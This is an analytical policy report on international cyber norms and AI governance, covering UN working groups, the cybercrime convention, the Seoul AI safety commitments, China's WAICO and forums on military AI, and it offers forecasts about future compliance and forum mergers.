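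Attribution is slow because it involves several tasks that can each fail. Investigators first have to link an intrusion to a known group, but intruders route their traffic through other people's machines and sometimes plant false clues. According to the US indictment, the GRU officers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated the malware of a North Korean group. Investigators then have to link the group to a government, which may require intercepted communications or a human source. Finally, ministers have to decide whether an accusation is worth exposing the source and straining relations with the accused. Political hesitation accounted for a good deal of the five years between the first Ukrainian blackout and the US indictment, since within weeks private researchers had linked the attack to the group behind it.

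No neutral body can shorten the process, because states have not agreed on any way to verify whether a party is keeping a commitment. James Lewis writes for RUSI that third-party verification would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. Kuwait proposed a more modest step, a "norms tracker" for the UN's planned capacity-building website. In *Breaking down the OEWG’s legacy*, Digital Watch expected the tracker to be delayed because some countries worried about sharing data and about politicisation.

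A state that is caught also suffers few consequences. Sanctions can freeze assets and ban travel, but intelligence officers may have no foreign assets and no plans to visit the countries that have charged them. Lewis observes that violations of sovereignty in cyberspace are now so routine that governments are used to them, and that only a handful have provoked the kind of reaction that troops crossing a border would. Devanny adds that harbouring cyber criminals has done surprisingly little damage to Russia's reputation. In July 2025, the month states adopted the OEWG's final report, NATO condemned Russian cyberattacks, Britain sanctioned GRU units and officers, and Singapore was dealing with an attack by a group linked to China.

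Lack of capacity explains much of the poor uptake, though not the breaches. A government needs a functioning emergency response team before it can answer requests for help, and available lawyers before it can publish a legal position. Developing countries raised this problem throughout the OEWG, and in 2026 many of them urged the Global Mechanism to get the proposed UN fund working. Devanny reports that the United States and the United Kingdom are cutting their assistance programmes, which worsens the prospects for outside help. Wealthy governments such as France and Germany, however, have enough staff to complete a survey. Such governments have probably published so little because publication is optional, nobody rewards it, and a list of gaps may embarrass them or help an attacker.

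States also want to keep the tools that the norms would restrain. Lewis estimates that perhaps fifty countries have offensive cyber capabilities and notes that Japan and NATO are moving towards "active cyber defence". In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed malware inside Russia's power grid as a warning, but President Trump denied the report. If the report was right, the United States has used a method much like the one it accuses China of using. By Lewis's account, even a narrower 2015 pledge between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets lasted only months.

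States seem to have breached the norms mainly because they were unwilling to give up their cyber tools. Slow attribution matters less, because the GRU kept attacking Ukraine after governments had identified it. The lack of verification and the weak penalties for breach also result partly from states' own choices. A government that expects to run similar operations has reason to avoid inspections and to avoid setting a standard of punishment that others might apply to it.

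### Failed restraint or a standard for accusation

Devanny argues that the norms failed, citing mainly states' violations of them. He thinks effort would be better spent on imposing stronger consequences on violators and on cooperation in smaller groups.

The political scientist Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis, who defend the norms, argued in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that public accusations can help build norms, because an accuser has to spell out which conduct is unacceptable and other governments can then agree or object. On this view, a breach may strengthen a norm if it draws a joint accusation, and does more damage if everyone ignores it.

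The record of accusations gives this view some support. In July 2021, the EU, NATO, the United States, Britain, Japan and others criticised China over attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. The EU described the activity as contrary to the norms that all UN members had endorsed, and urged China not to allow its territory to be used for it, which is close to the wording of norm (c). Western governments also became quicker to assign blame, taking more than four years to accuse Russia of the 2015 blackout, eight months for NotPetya, and eleven weeks for the attack on the satellite company Viasat at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But the norms may have contributed little to this change, because the invasion had removed most of the diplomatic reasons for waiting and Western investigators had had years of practice against the same opponent.

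It is also unclear whether governments needed the norms to impose sanctions. The EU's cyber sanctions law has its own definition of the attacks it covers, and the American indictments relied on US criminal law. Governments could have imposed the same penalties without the 2015 report, though the penalties might have been harder to explain to countries outside the alliance.

Better evidence could help decide between the two views. If governments use the norms as a standard, states not allied with the victim should begin to join accusations and cite particular norms, including against their own partners. Accusations that cite a norm should also attract wider support than similar ones that do not. If the norms restrain behaviour, protected targets should suffer less than comparable unprotected ones after 2015, and groups should change their targets after being publicly accused. Records showing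 that planners had rejected an operation because of a norm would be stronger evidence, but intelligence agencies are unlikely to release them.

So far, most of the governments joining these accusations have been American allies and partners, and the GRU returned to the same kind of target after being exposed. Devanny's argument about restraint is the stronger one. The norms have given governments a shared vocabulary for complaints, which is useful but much less than the 2015 text recommended.

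### The company promises made in Seoul

States have not yet made AI safety promises precise enough to test in this way, but companies have. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, the Chinese company Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

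Each company promised to assess a model's risks throughout development, to explain how it planned to keep them below its own thresholds, and to stop if it could not. It also promised to give someone internal responsibility for these commitments, to be open about how it carried them out, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played. The only firm deadline was for publishing a safety framework, due by the Paris summit of February 2025.

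Companies did better on publication than states did with the cyber norms. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories. This means 60 per cent of the twenty signatories had published within a year. Several had published only days before the summit. xAI released a draft and promised a revision within three months, but took six. The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts published in February 2026, counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025.

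The frameworks were weaker. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, graded twelve of them against sixty-five criteria and gave scores from 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so they demand more than the Seoul text does. But nearly all the frameworks also lacked something central to the Seoul promise, a specified level of capability at which the company would pause development. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours much stricter control of AI, graded eight companies and gave none an overall mark above C+, or above D for its plans to keep control of very advanced systems.

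Some companies have also loosened their conditions for stopping. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training on its own if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would not help if others carried on. Neither change clearly broke the Seoul commitments, because each company sets and may revise its own thresholds.

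At least one alleged breach has led to a dispute. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise of transparency. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It had earlier described the first release as experimental. The Seoul text does not settle whether an experimental release to the public counts as deployment, and no one has the authority to rule on it.

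Much of this resembles the cyber record. The signatories choose their own thresholds, as states choose which of their infrastructure is critical. They also judge their own compliance, and have found it easier to publish documents than to bind themselves to stop. Competition discourages unilateral restraint in both settings because a company that pauses may lose customers and a state that gives up an intrusion may lose an advantage in war.

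Companies differ from states in having a government above them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The original Seoul promise was voluntary, but a legislature could turn part of it into law without the consent of every signatory. No legislature can do that to the states that endorsed the cyber norms. Company promises are therefore a better guide to how competitors behave under a voluntary text than to what happens after someone starts enforcing it. (Whether outsiders could verify AI promises more easily than cyber ones is a separate question.)

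### Forecast: national follow-up to the next AI text

There is about an 85 per cent chance that, two years after the next voluntary AI safety agreement is adopted, fewer than a third of the governments that endorsed it will have published an account of how they carried out the step it asked of them. The forecast covers the next such agreement that at least sixty governments endorse, including the United States and China, and that asks each of them to take a specific step at home, such as producing a national risk assessment or setting up a body to test models.

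If a third or more publish one, the forecast is wrong. A collective statement by a regional organisation does not count for its members. If no such text appears by the end of 2028, the forecast is untested. The cyber record would justify an even higher figure, since only six governments appear in Pawlak's lists eleven years after the norms were agreed, and only thirty-five had published legal positions by 2025. The 15 per cent allows for a serious AI accident that makes governments more eager to show what they have done, or for a deadline in the text, which seems to have helped in Seoul.

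## Forum shopping and rival negotiating tracks

Forum shopping means choosing or creating the negotiating body most likely to give the result one wants. Scholars often use the term more narrowly, for choosing among existing bodies to win a single decision. For example, a government with a trade complaint may be able to choose between the World Trade Organization and a regional tribunal. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier, 2009) contrasts this with regime shifting, in which a government moves a subject to a different body to change the rules themselves. *Contested Multilateralism* (Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, 2014) describes a further tactic, competitive regime creation, in which a dissatisfied coalition sets up a new body to challenge the old one.

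Unlike a trade complaint, which ends with a ruling, a competing body acquires a chair, a budget and members who may not want to close it. Russia created a competing body for the talks on state behaviour in cyberspace. On cybercrime, it moved the subject from the Council of Europe to the UN, although this required a new UN treaty.

### The twin resolutions of 2018

After the fifth GGE failed, the United States wanted another expert group and Russia wanted talks open to every UN member. The General Assembly passed Russia's resolution on 5 December 2018 by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American one on 22 December by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. Each sponsor voted against the other's text. Since the Assembly has 193 members, at least 64 must have voted for both.

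According to *Regulating Cyberspace* (Marconi and Greco, 2025), Russian diplomats said an open group would end "club agreements". The United States, Australia, Canada and the EU did not want the open group to become the only venue, partly because they feared sovereignty would dominate the talks there. The Philippines urged the two sponsors to work together and avoid redundancy.

| | First OEWG | Sixth GGE |
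|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Russia | United States |
| Members | All UN members | 25 states |
| Chair | Jürg Lauber, Switzerland | Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil |
| Shared subjects | Threats, norms, international law, confidence-building, capacity-building | The same five |
| Mandate on norms | Develop them further and, if necessary, change them or add others | Study them and promote their implementation |
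| Extra task | Study a regular UN dialogue on the subject | Collect national views on international law |
| Report agreed | 12 March 2021 | 28 May 2021 |

The mandates overlapped almost completely. The main difference was that the OEWG could rewrite the norms, which Russia wanted and Western governments feared. Its report reaffirmed the norms without rewriting any and asked states to name contact points for emergencies. Proposals that failed to win agreement, including those for new norms, went into a separate summary by the chair, which did not need the members' approval.

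The GGE agreed on its report eleven weeks later. The experts added guidance on each of the eleven norms, and fifteen of their governments contributed papers on how they interpret international law. The experts also mentioned international humanitarian law by name, which the OEWG had not managed to do. Otherwise, a diplomat could cite both reports without contradiction.

The overlap in membership probably helped. All twenty-five governments in the GGE also sat in the OEWG, so a government that took incompatible positions in the two would have contradicted itself. The OEWG also finished first, so the GGE's experts could see what the wider membership would accept. The change of US administration in January 2021 may have mattered as much as either factor. That December, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote,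 less than three months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

### A Programme of Action or a permanent working group

Governments were already competing over what should come next before either group reported. In October 2020 France, Egypt and some forty other governments proposed a Programme of Action, a permanent forum loosely modelled on the UN's 2001 programme against the illicit trade in small arms. One of its stated purposes was to end the double track. Governments would reaffirm the existing norms, meet regularly and use working groups to help one another carry them out.

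Russia moved faster, securing a second OEWG on 31 December 2020 by 92 votes to 50, with 21 abstentions. The first OEWG had ten weeks left and was supposed to be considering what should follow it, so Western governments complained that the resolution prejudged the answer. But the resolution gave Russia's preferred format a mandate until 2025, and anyone who wanted a different forum would have to argue for it inside the new group or pursue it elsewhere.

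In December 2022 the UN General Assembly welcomed the Programme of Action, backed by France and its partners, by 156 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. Russia and several other states countered with a proposal for a permanent open-ended working group (OEWG). In 2023 the two camps again submitted competing resolutions, and the Assembly again adopted both.

The forum's design mattered because it would affect which subjects made progress. In a permanent OEWG, states would discuss everything in plenary. Interface explains that many governments found this unacceptable because plenary debates cover broad agendas through prepared statements and rarely get into technical detail. They wanted thematic groups that would turn existing norms into practical work. Russia wanted a treaty, and a forum devoted to carrying out voluntary norms could have made those norms the final result. China later suggested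 a compromise that kept the plenary format but set some sessions aside for particular subjects.

The contest ended inside the OEWG. In July 2024 its members agreed that the permanent forum would have thematic groups as well as plenaries. That autumn Singapore, as chair, submitted a single resolution on the subject, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The July 2025 agreement settled the remaining details.

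Interface calls the result a notable success for the Western camp, because much of the structure resembles the original Programme of Action. Western governments also avoided a thematic group on international law, which some of them thought Russia would use to promote its treaty. Russia got a forum that decides by consensus and keeps the question of new norms open. The Global Mechanism's full title is also a compromise. It joins "Developments in the Field of ICTs", which echoes the title of Russia's 2018 resolution, to "Advancing Responsible State Behaviour", which comes from the American one.

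This merger was easier than most would be. Both tracks belonged to the same General Assembly committee and had the same secretariat, and every state on either side was already a member of the OEWG. Merging them did not require amending a treaty or closing a headquarters.

### Cybercrime moves to the UN

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first international treaty on cybercrime. Its parties agree to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud and help one another obtain electronic evidence. Countries outside Europe can join, and the convention has eighty-two parties, including the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and the Philippines, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

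Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it. Its representatives concluded that one article infringed on Russia's sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former head of the secretariat of the convention's committee, has argued that they misread the article. Russia presented its own draft at a meeting of security service chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016 and sent a version to the UN in 2017.

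In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a new treaty. Fewer than half of the UN's members supported it, but a resolution needs only a majority of those voting for or against. Most of the opponents joined the negotiations anyway, because staying away would have left the text to Russia and its allies. The committee could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, so neither camp could impose its draft or block the other's.

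Russia got the UN cybercrime treaty it had asked for, but without much of the content it wanted. According to Meduza, Russia had sought to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", and ended up with a treaty on hacking and fraud. In the last session, Iran tried to remove a paragraph on human rights and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

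The UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and 72 states signed at the ceremony, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Germany, Estonia and Canada signed in the summer of 2026, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. By 4 December 2026, ninety-six countries had signed and three had ratified, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The United States has not signed. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force, so for now police can use only the Budapest Convention.

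The three countries that have ratified the treaty are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejected three articles on sexual offences, which cover child abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Russia also plans to attach reservations, although it proposed the treaty.

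### The human-rights objections and the replies

Rights groups and technology companies object more to the powers the convention gives governments than to its list of crimes. Governments can ask one another for electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. In some countries that includes gay sex or criticism of the government. The convention leaves most of the safeguards on surveillance to each country's own law, which is weakest in the places where people most need protection. Security researchers also worry that prosecutors could treat good-faith testing of computer systems as hacking.

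Supporters answer that no party may use the convention to suppress human rights, and that a government can refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. Meduza points out that the Budapest Convention also requires parties to be able to intercept traffic in real time, and that the new treaty does not oblige anyone to record a whole population's communications. Countries that never joined the Budapest Convention have had trouble getting evidence from abroad, and the new treaty could help them. Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) describes a cooperation network that would answer requests around the clock. It adds that this is the first international treaty to recognise the non-consensual sharing of intimate images as an offence, though Qatar's reservation seems at odds with that.

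Germany can use its right to refuse if a Russian prosecutor asks for a dissident's emails, but that right offers no protection when both governments involved want the dissident in prison. How serious the objections are therefore depends a good deal on how many requests authoritarian governments send each other, which nobody can measure before the convention is in force.

Russia and China already want to add offences to those in the UN Cybercrime Convention, and governments are due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a supplementary protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. China wants to criminalise the intentional spread of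 false information using AI. The EU, Norway, Britain and New Zealand have replied, in various forms, that proponents should first show a gap in the existing treaties.

Russia's proposals revive several ideas that negotiators had already rejected. A single vote does not reveal this drawback of moving a subject to another forum. Once the UN had become a place where states write criminal law for the internet, the states that had lost the first round could try again there. They still face obstacles, since the convention needs sixty parties before its members can adopt a protocol, and governments have failed to agree on rules for their future meetings, mainly because they disagree about the role of campaign groups and other outsiders.

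### What the rivalry cost and what it gained

The most obvious drawback was lost time. Between 2019 and 2021, diplomats discussed the same five subjects in two groups. Ministries with one cyber official, or none, had to follow the open group, while better-staffed governments attended both. States argued over the permanent forum for nearly five years, from October 2020 to July 2025, and added no norms during that time.

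The merger left some duplication. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (OEWG & Global Mechanism)* warns of "institutional sprawl" within the new forum, which can add roundtables and ad hoc groups to its plenaries and thematic groups. The cybercrime treaty remains on a separate track with its own committee, so ransomware can come up on either track.

Rival sponsors also quoted the agreed texts selectively. Russia's 2018 resolution listed thirteen "rules, norms and principles" where the 2015 experts had listed eleven norms. One of the additions was that accusations against states should be substantiated. The experts had agreed to this, but had put it in their section on international law. Moving it into the list of norms gave more prominence to a sentence that suited Russia, a government often accused of cyberattacks. Western governments objected that Russia had altered a carefully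 negotiated text, which was one reason they voted against the resolution. In 2021 both groups returned to the original eleven norms.

However, many more governments took part. In the second OEWG, interface found that a broader range of delegations spoke as the years went on, with an especially marked rise in statements by African states in the last sessions. Marconi and Greco's interviewees caution that small countries often could not match the expertise of large ones, and that the expanded group found it harder to agree. Still, after 2021 no one could plausibly dismiss the norms as rules that a couple of dozen governments had written for everyone else.

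A single open group could have produced most of this without a rival. But Western governments had been content with small expert groups for fifteen years, and in 2018 they voted against the open one. Without Russia's resolution they would probably have set up only another GGE, so the rivalry partly explains the wider membership. It contributed less to the content of the 2021 reports. The main exception was the GGE's guidance on the norms, which the open group could not easily have produced.

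Russia obtained an open-ended working group and a UN treaty on cybercrime, but its opponents took part in both negotiations and wrote much of the resulting texts. Sponsoring these forums gave Russia a say over the agenda and a place to keep pressing its demands, though neither case shows that a sponsor gets the text it wants.

### The AI resolutions of 2024 and the scientific panel

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American and a Chinese resolution on AI within four months of each other, which superficially resembles what happened in 2018. The American resolution, adopted on 21 March, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, adopted on 1 July, was about helping developing countries build AI capacity. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a fairly clear reference to US export restrictions on advanced chips.

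The differences from 2018 are larger than the similarities. The Assembly adopted both the American and Chinese resolutions without a vote. China was among more than 120 co-sponsors of the American text, and the United States supported the Chinese one. Both texts dealt only with civilian AI, and neither created a negotiating group, so there was no new body to control. The two governments were competing for credit with developing countries, a milder rivalry than competing to write the rules.

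In August 2025 the Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Opposition appeared in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members. The United States called for a vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Russia, China and most American allies voted for the appointments. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

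The United States did not set up a rival to the UN panel, and it sent a White House adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue in July, where the panel presented its first report. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

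There is already a second scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues in July thought the two publications were helping different forums converge on the same list of risks, such as the misuse of biology and the loss of individual autonomy. This resembles 2021, when many of the same governments worked on both cyber reports. However, agreement on risks is easier to share between forums than agreement on what to do about them, and neither publication commits a government to anything.

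### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* suggests that Beijing saw a gap it could fill while the United States pursued an "America First" policy. WAICO is the closest match in AI diplomacy to competitive regime creation because it is a separate intergovernmental organisation with its own founding treaty and Shanghai headquarters.

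Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry counted thirty-eight founding members by 9 November. China had just become the first to ratify. The ministry still described the work as "preparatory", so the organisation is not yet operating.

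Observers disagree about whether WAICO is a rival to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". But Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also attended the signing. China voted for the UN panel and takes part in the Global Dialogue, so it seems to be adding a forum it can lead while staying active in UN forums that it cannot lead.

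Several participants in the July discussion called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, which looks overstated given the ten on AsiaOne's list. Their point about commitments is stronger. WAICO's stated aims include safe AI, but the concrete offers so far concern access and training, such as the 5,000 training places that President Xi promised developing countries over five years. An organisation like this could draw attention and diplomats away from the UN talks without producing a competing set of safety rules.

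The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. It launched in December 2025 and had twenty-four signatories by the summer. It is not a safety forum either. Some of the experts feared that the two groupings together would encourage governments to see AI diplomacy as a choice between two blocs. But Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, much as dozens of governments voted for both cyber resolutions in 2018.

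### Three forums for military AI

Talks on military AI are more divided among forums than the cyber talks ever were. Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The General Assembly's First Committee also discusses autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which cover military AI in general.

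| Forum | What one unwilling state can do | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CCW | Block any decision | November 2026: two years of drafting, with no commitment to a treaty |
| General Assembly | Vote against, and lose | 2025: vote to hold informal exchanges in Geneva |
| REAIM summits | Decline to endorse | February 2026: 35 of 85 countries endorsed the declaration |

REAIM has lost support. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, but China did not. The United States and China both declined to endorse the text at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

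The most important meeting of 2026 was the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. The convention has 128 parties, and 98 states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to a campaign group's count reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered the subject. This is nearly the reverse of Russia's position in the cyber talks, where it has argued for decades that existing law is not enough. Each government seems to favour new law where it expects the law to constrain others more than itself, rather than having a fixed view on treaties.

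*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the mandate's wording through the last night. The majority began with a mandate to "negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward. The experts will now draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

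Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that governments serious about the subject will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments did this after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate on their own, and they had a treaty within fourteen months. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW conference in 2006. Most governments have joined these treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both.

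In the cyber talks, the dissatisfied party was a great power that wanted more than the existing group would give it. On autonomous weapons, the great powers are content with the CCW, where they can block decisions, so it is the majority that has a motive to leave. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stronger than anything the CCW will agree to, though it would leave out the states with the most advanced weapons. It might still influence them, as the landmine ban seems to have discouraged some use and trade by countries that never joined. But an autonomous weapon can differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, so outsiders would find it harder than with landmines to notice a breach and shame the state responsible.

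### Forecast: merger or further splitting

There is about a 90 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, governments will not have merged any two of six AI forums into one in which both the United States and China take part. The six are the Global Dialogue, the AI summits, WAICO, the CCW's expert group, the UN exchanges on military AI and REAIM. A formal decision to close two of them and hand their work to a single successor would prove the forecast wrong. A forum that stopped meeting, as REAIM could well do, would not count. The cyber tracks did merge, but they shared a committee, a secretariat and most of their members. The AI forums have different founders and legal bases, and China has little reason to dissolve WAICO, which it has only just ratified.

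There is about a 35 per cent chance that at least fifty governments will have begun formal negotiations on a binding autonomous weapons treaty outside the CCW by the end of 2028. Many states want a treaty, which would justify a higher figure, but the new drafting mandate gives hesitant ones a reason to wait until it expires.

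## Sovereignty and the dispute over international law

The rivalry over forums grew out of an older disagreement about how far outsiders may interfere in a state's networks and what law limits that state's operations in other states' networks. Diplomats on all sides invoke sovereignty in this dispute, which can be a legal right or just a way of presenting a case.

In law, sovereignty means independence. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, quotes the usual definition from a 1928 arbitration award, the right to exercise the functions of a state in a territory "to the exclusion of any other State". A government may therefore regulate the servers inside its borders, and foreign police may not search them without its consent. The United Nations expert report of 2013 confirmed that sovereignty applies to ICT infrastructure. A sovereign state is still subject to international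 law. Kułaga (2024) explains in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that sovereignty also enables states to make international law and bind themselves to it. A government that joins a treaty is using its sovereignty, even if the treaty limits what it may do.

Sovereignty framing means presenting an issue as a matter of a state's right to govern its own territory without outside interference. The argument may have a strong legal basis, as when a government complains of foreign malware in its power grid. The basis is much weaker when a government uses the argument to dismiss criticism of its censorship, because most governments have ratified treaties that protect free expression.

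### Information security and the codes of conduct

Western governments generally use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion or damage. Russia and China use "information security" in diplomacy to cover these protections and also protection from content that a government finds threatening. A foreign website that urges people to protest against their president may therefore threaten information security, though it has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

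Russia set out the wider concept in a 2011 draft treaty, available as Interkomitet's *Concept of a Convention on International Information Security*. The draft defined the "information space" to include activity that affects "individual and social consciousness". Its list of the main threats to peace included disinformation that erodes "traditional cultural, moral, ethical, and aesthetic values". Each state would govern its own information space under its own laws.

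The same year, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct, attached to *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011). States that subscribed would have cooperated to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Under that wording, a government could have asked its neighbour to help silence an exile's blog. Subscribers would also have promised to fully respect freedom of information, but only "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations".

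Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the sponsors of the revised code in 2015. McKune (2015), in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*, compared the two versions for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The sponsors dropped the reference to the spiritual and cultural environment and replaced deference to national law with the limits on expression allowed by the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. They also added a pledge not to use ICTs "to interfere in the internal affairs of other States" in order to undermine their stability.

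The new code did not reassure McKune, who concluded that its sponsors wanted to make existing censorship look compatible with human rights law. It quoted the permitted restrictions at length but did not mention privacy, which had become a major UN subject after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. But the revision brought the code closer to language that most states had already accepted, and its criticism of American dominance appealed to governments that were not close to the sponsors. The expert groups of 2013 and 2015 only "noted" the codes, without endorsing them.

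The United Nations General Assembly later voted to adopt some of the language on content. In the Russian-sponsored resolution that created the first OEWG in 2018, it reaffirmed the "right and duty of States" to combat "false or distorted news" that could amount to interference in their internal affairs.

Russia returned to the treaty in 2023, submitting a new outline with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria. The *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations* borrows heavily from the UN reports, including most of the eleven norms. It also gives each state a sovereign right to manage its "information and cultural space", and lists information that harms a state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" as a threat. The sponsors of the code had removed a similar phrase from it in 2015. The outline also lists as a threat the lack of institutions to ensure "de-anonymization"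 online, which would help catch dissidents as well as hackers.

This history helps explain why Western delegations distrusted proposals that looked harmless. Non-interference in internal affairs is an old rule, but if foreign websites count as interference, the rule would commit states to censorship. Western practice has also moved somewhat towards treating content as a security problem. In March 2022, the EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, calling them a threat to public order and security. The ban was very different from routine censorship because it responded to a war and could be challenged in court, but it made the contrast between Western states and those that censor less clear.

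### The failure of the fifth expert group

The 2015 experts avoided the hardest legal questions. Western governments wanted to mention self-defence and others refused, so the report recalled that the UN Charter "applies in its entirety", which covers the article on self-defence without naming it. The report also listed principles of humanitarian law without naming their source, and each side could read both passages as it liked. The General Assembly had instructed the fifth GGE, which met in 2016 and 2017, to study how international law applies, so that group had less room for ambiguous wording.

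According to ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, the talks failed over paragraph 34 of the draft report. It dealt with three bodies of law:

- **Self-defence.** Article 51 of the Charter lets a state use force against an armed attack. The dispute was over saying explicitly that a cyber operation could be such an attack.
- **Countermeasures.** A state that suffers an unlawful act may respond with steps short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, such as hacking into the attacker's systems, to make the wrongdoer comply with the law.
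- **International humanitarian law.** The draft referred to this law by name, as the 2015 report had not.

CCDCOE's *Back to Square One?* names Russia, China and Cuba as the opponents. Cuba explained its refusal publicly on the last day, 23 June 2017. *Declaration by Miguel Rodríguez, Representative of Cuba, at the Final Session* (2017) accused some members of trying to "convert cyberspace into a theater of military operations". Rodríguez argued that the draft equated malicious use of ICTs with armed attack, which gave powerful states an excuse for sanctions and even military action against anyone they blamed. He also argued that mentioning humanitarian law would legitimise war in cyberspace. Cuba wanted a binding treaty instead, and a working group open to every UN member.

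The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied the same day in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* (Markoff, 2017). She had sought clear statements on all three subjects, and she concluded that governments unwilling to affirm this law believed themselves free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions". A report that discussed peaceful settlement but left out lawful responses would neither deter attackers nor tell victims that the law limits how they may retaliate.

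Cuba and the United States therefore both claimed to be preventing escalation. Cuba feared that naming a right to respond would encourage strong states to use it on evidence nobody else could check, while the United States feared that leaving it out would make attackers and victims unsure what the other might do.

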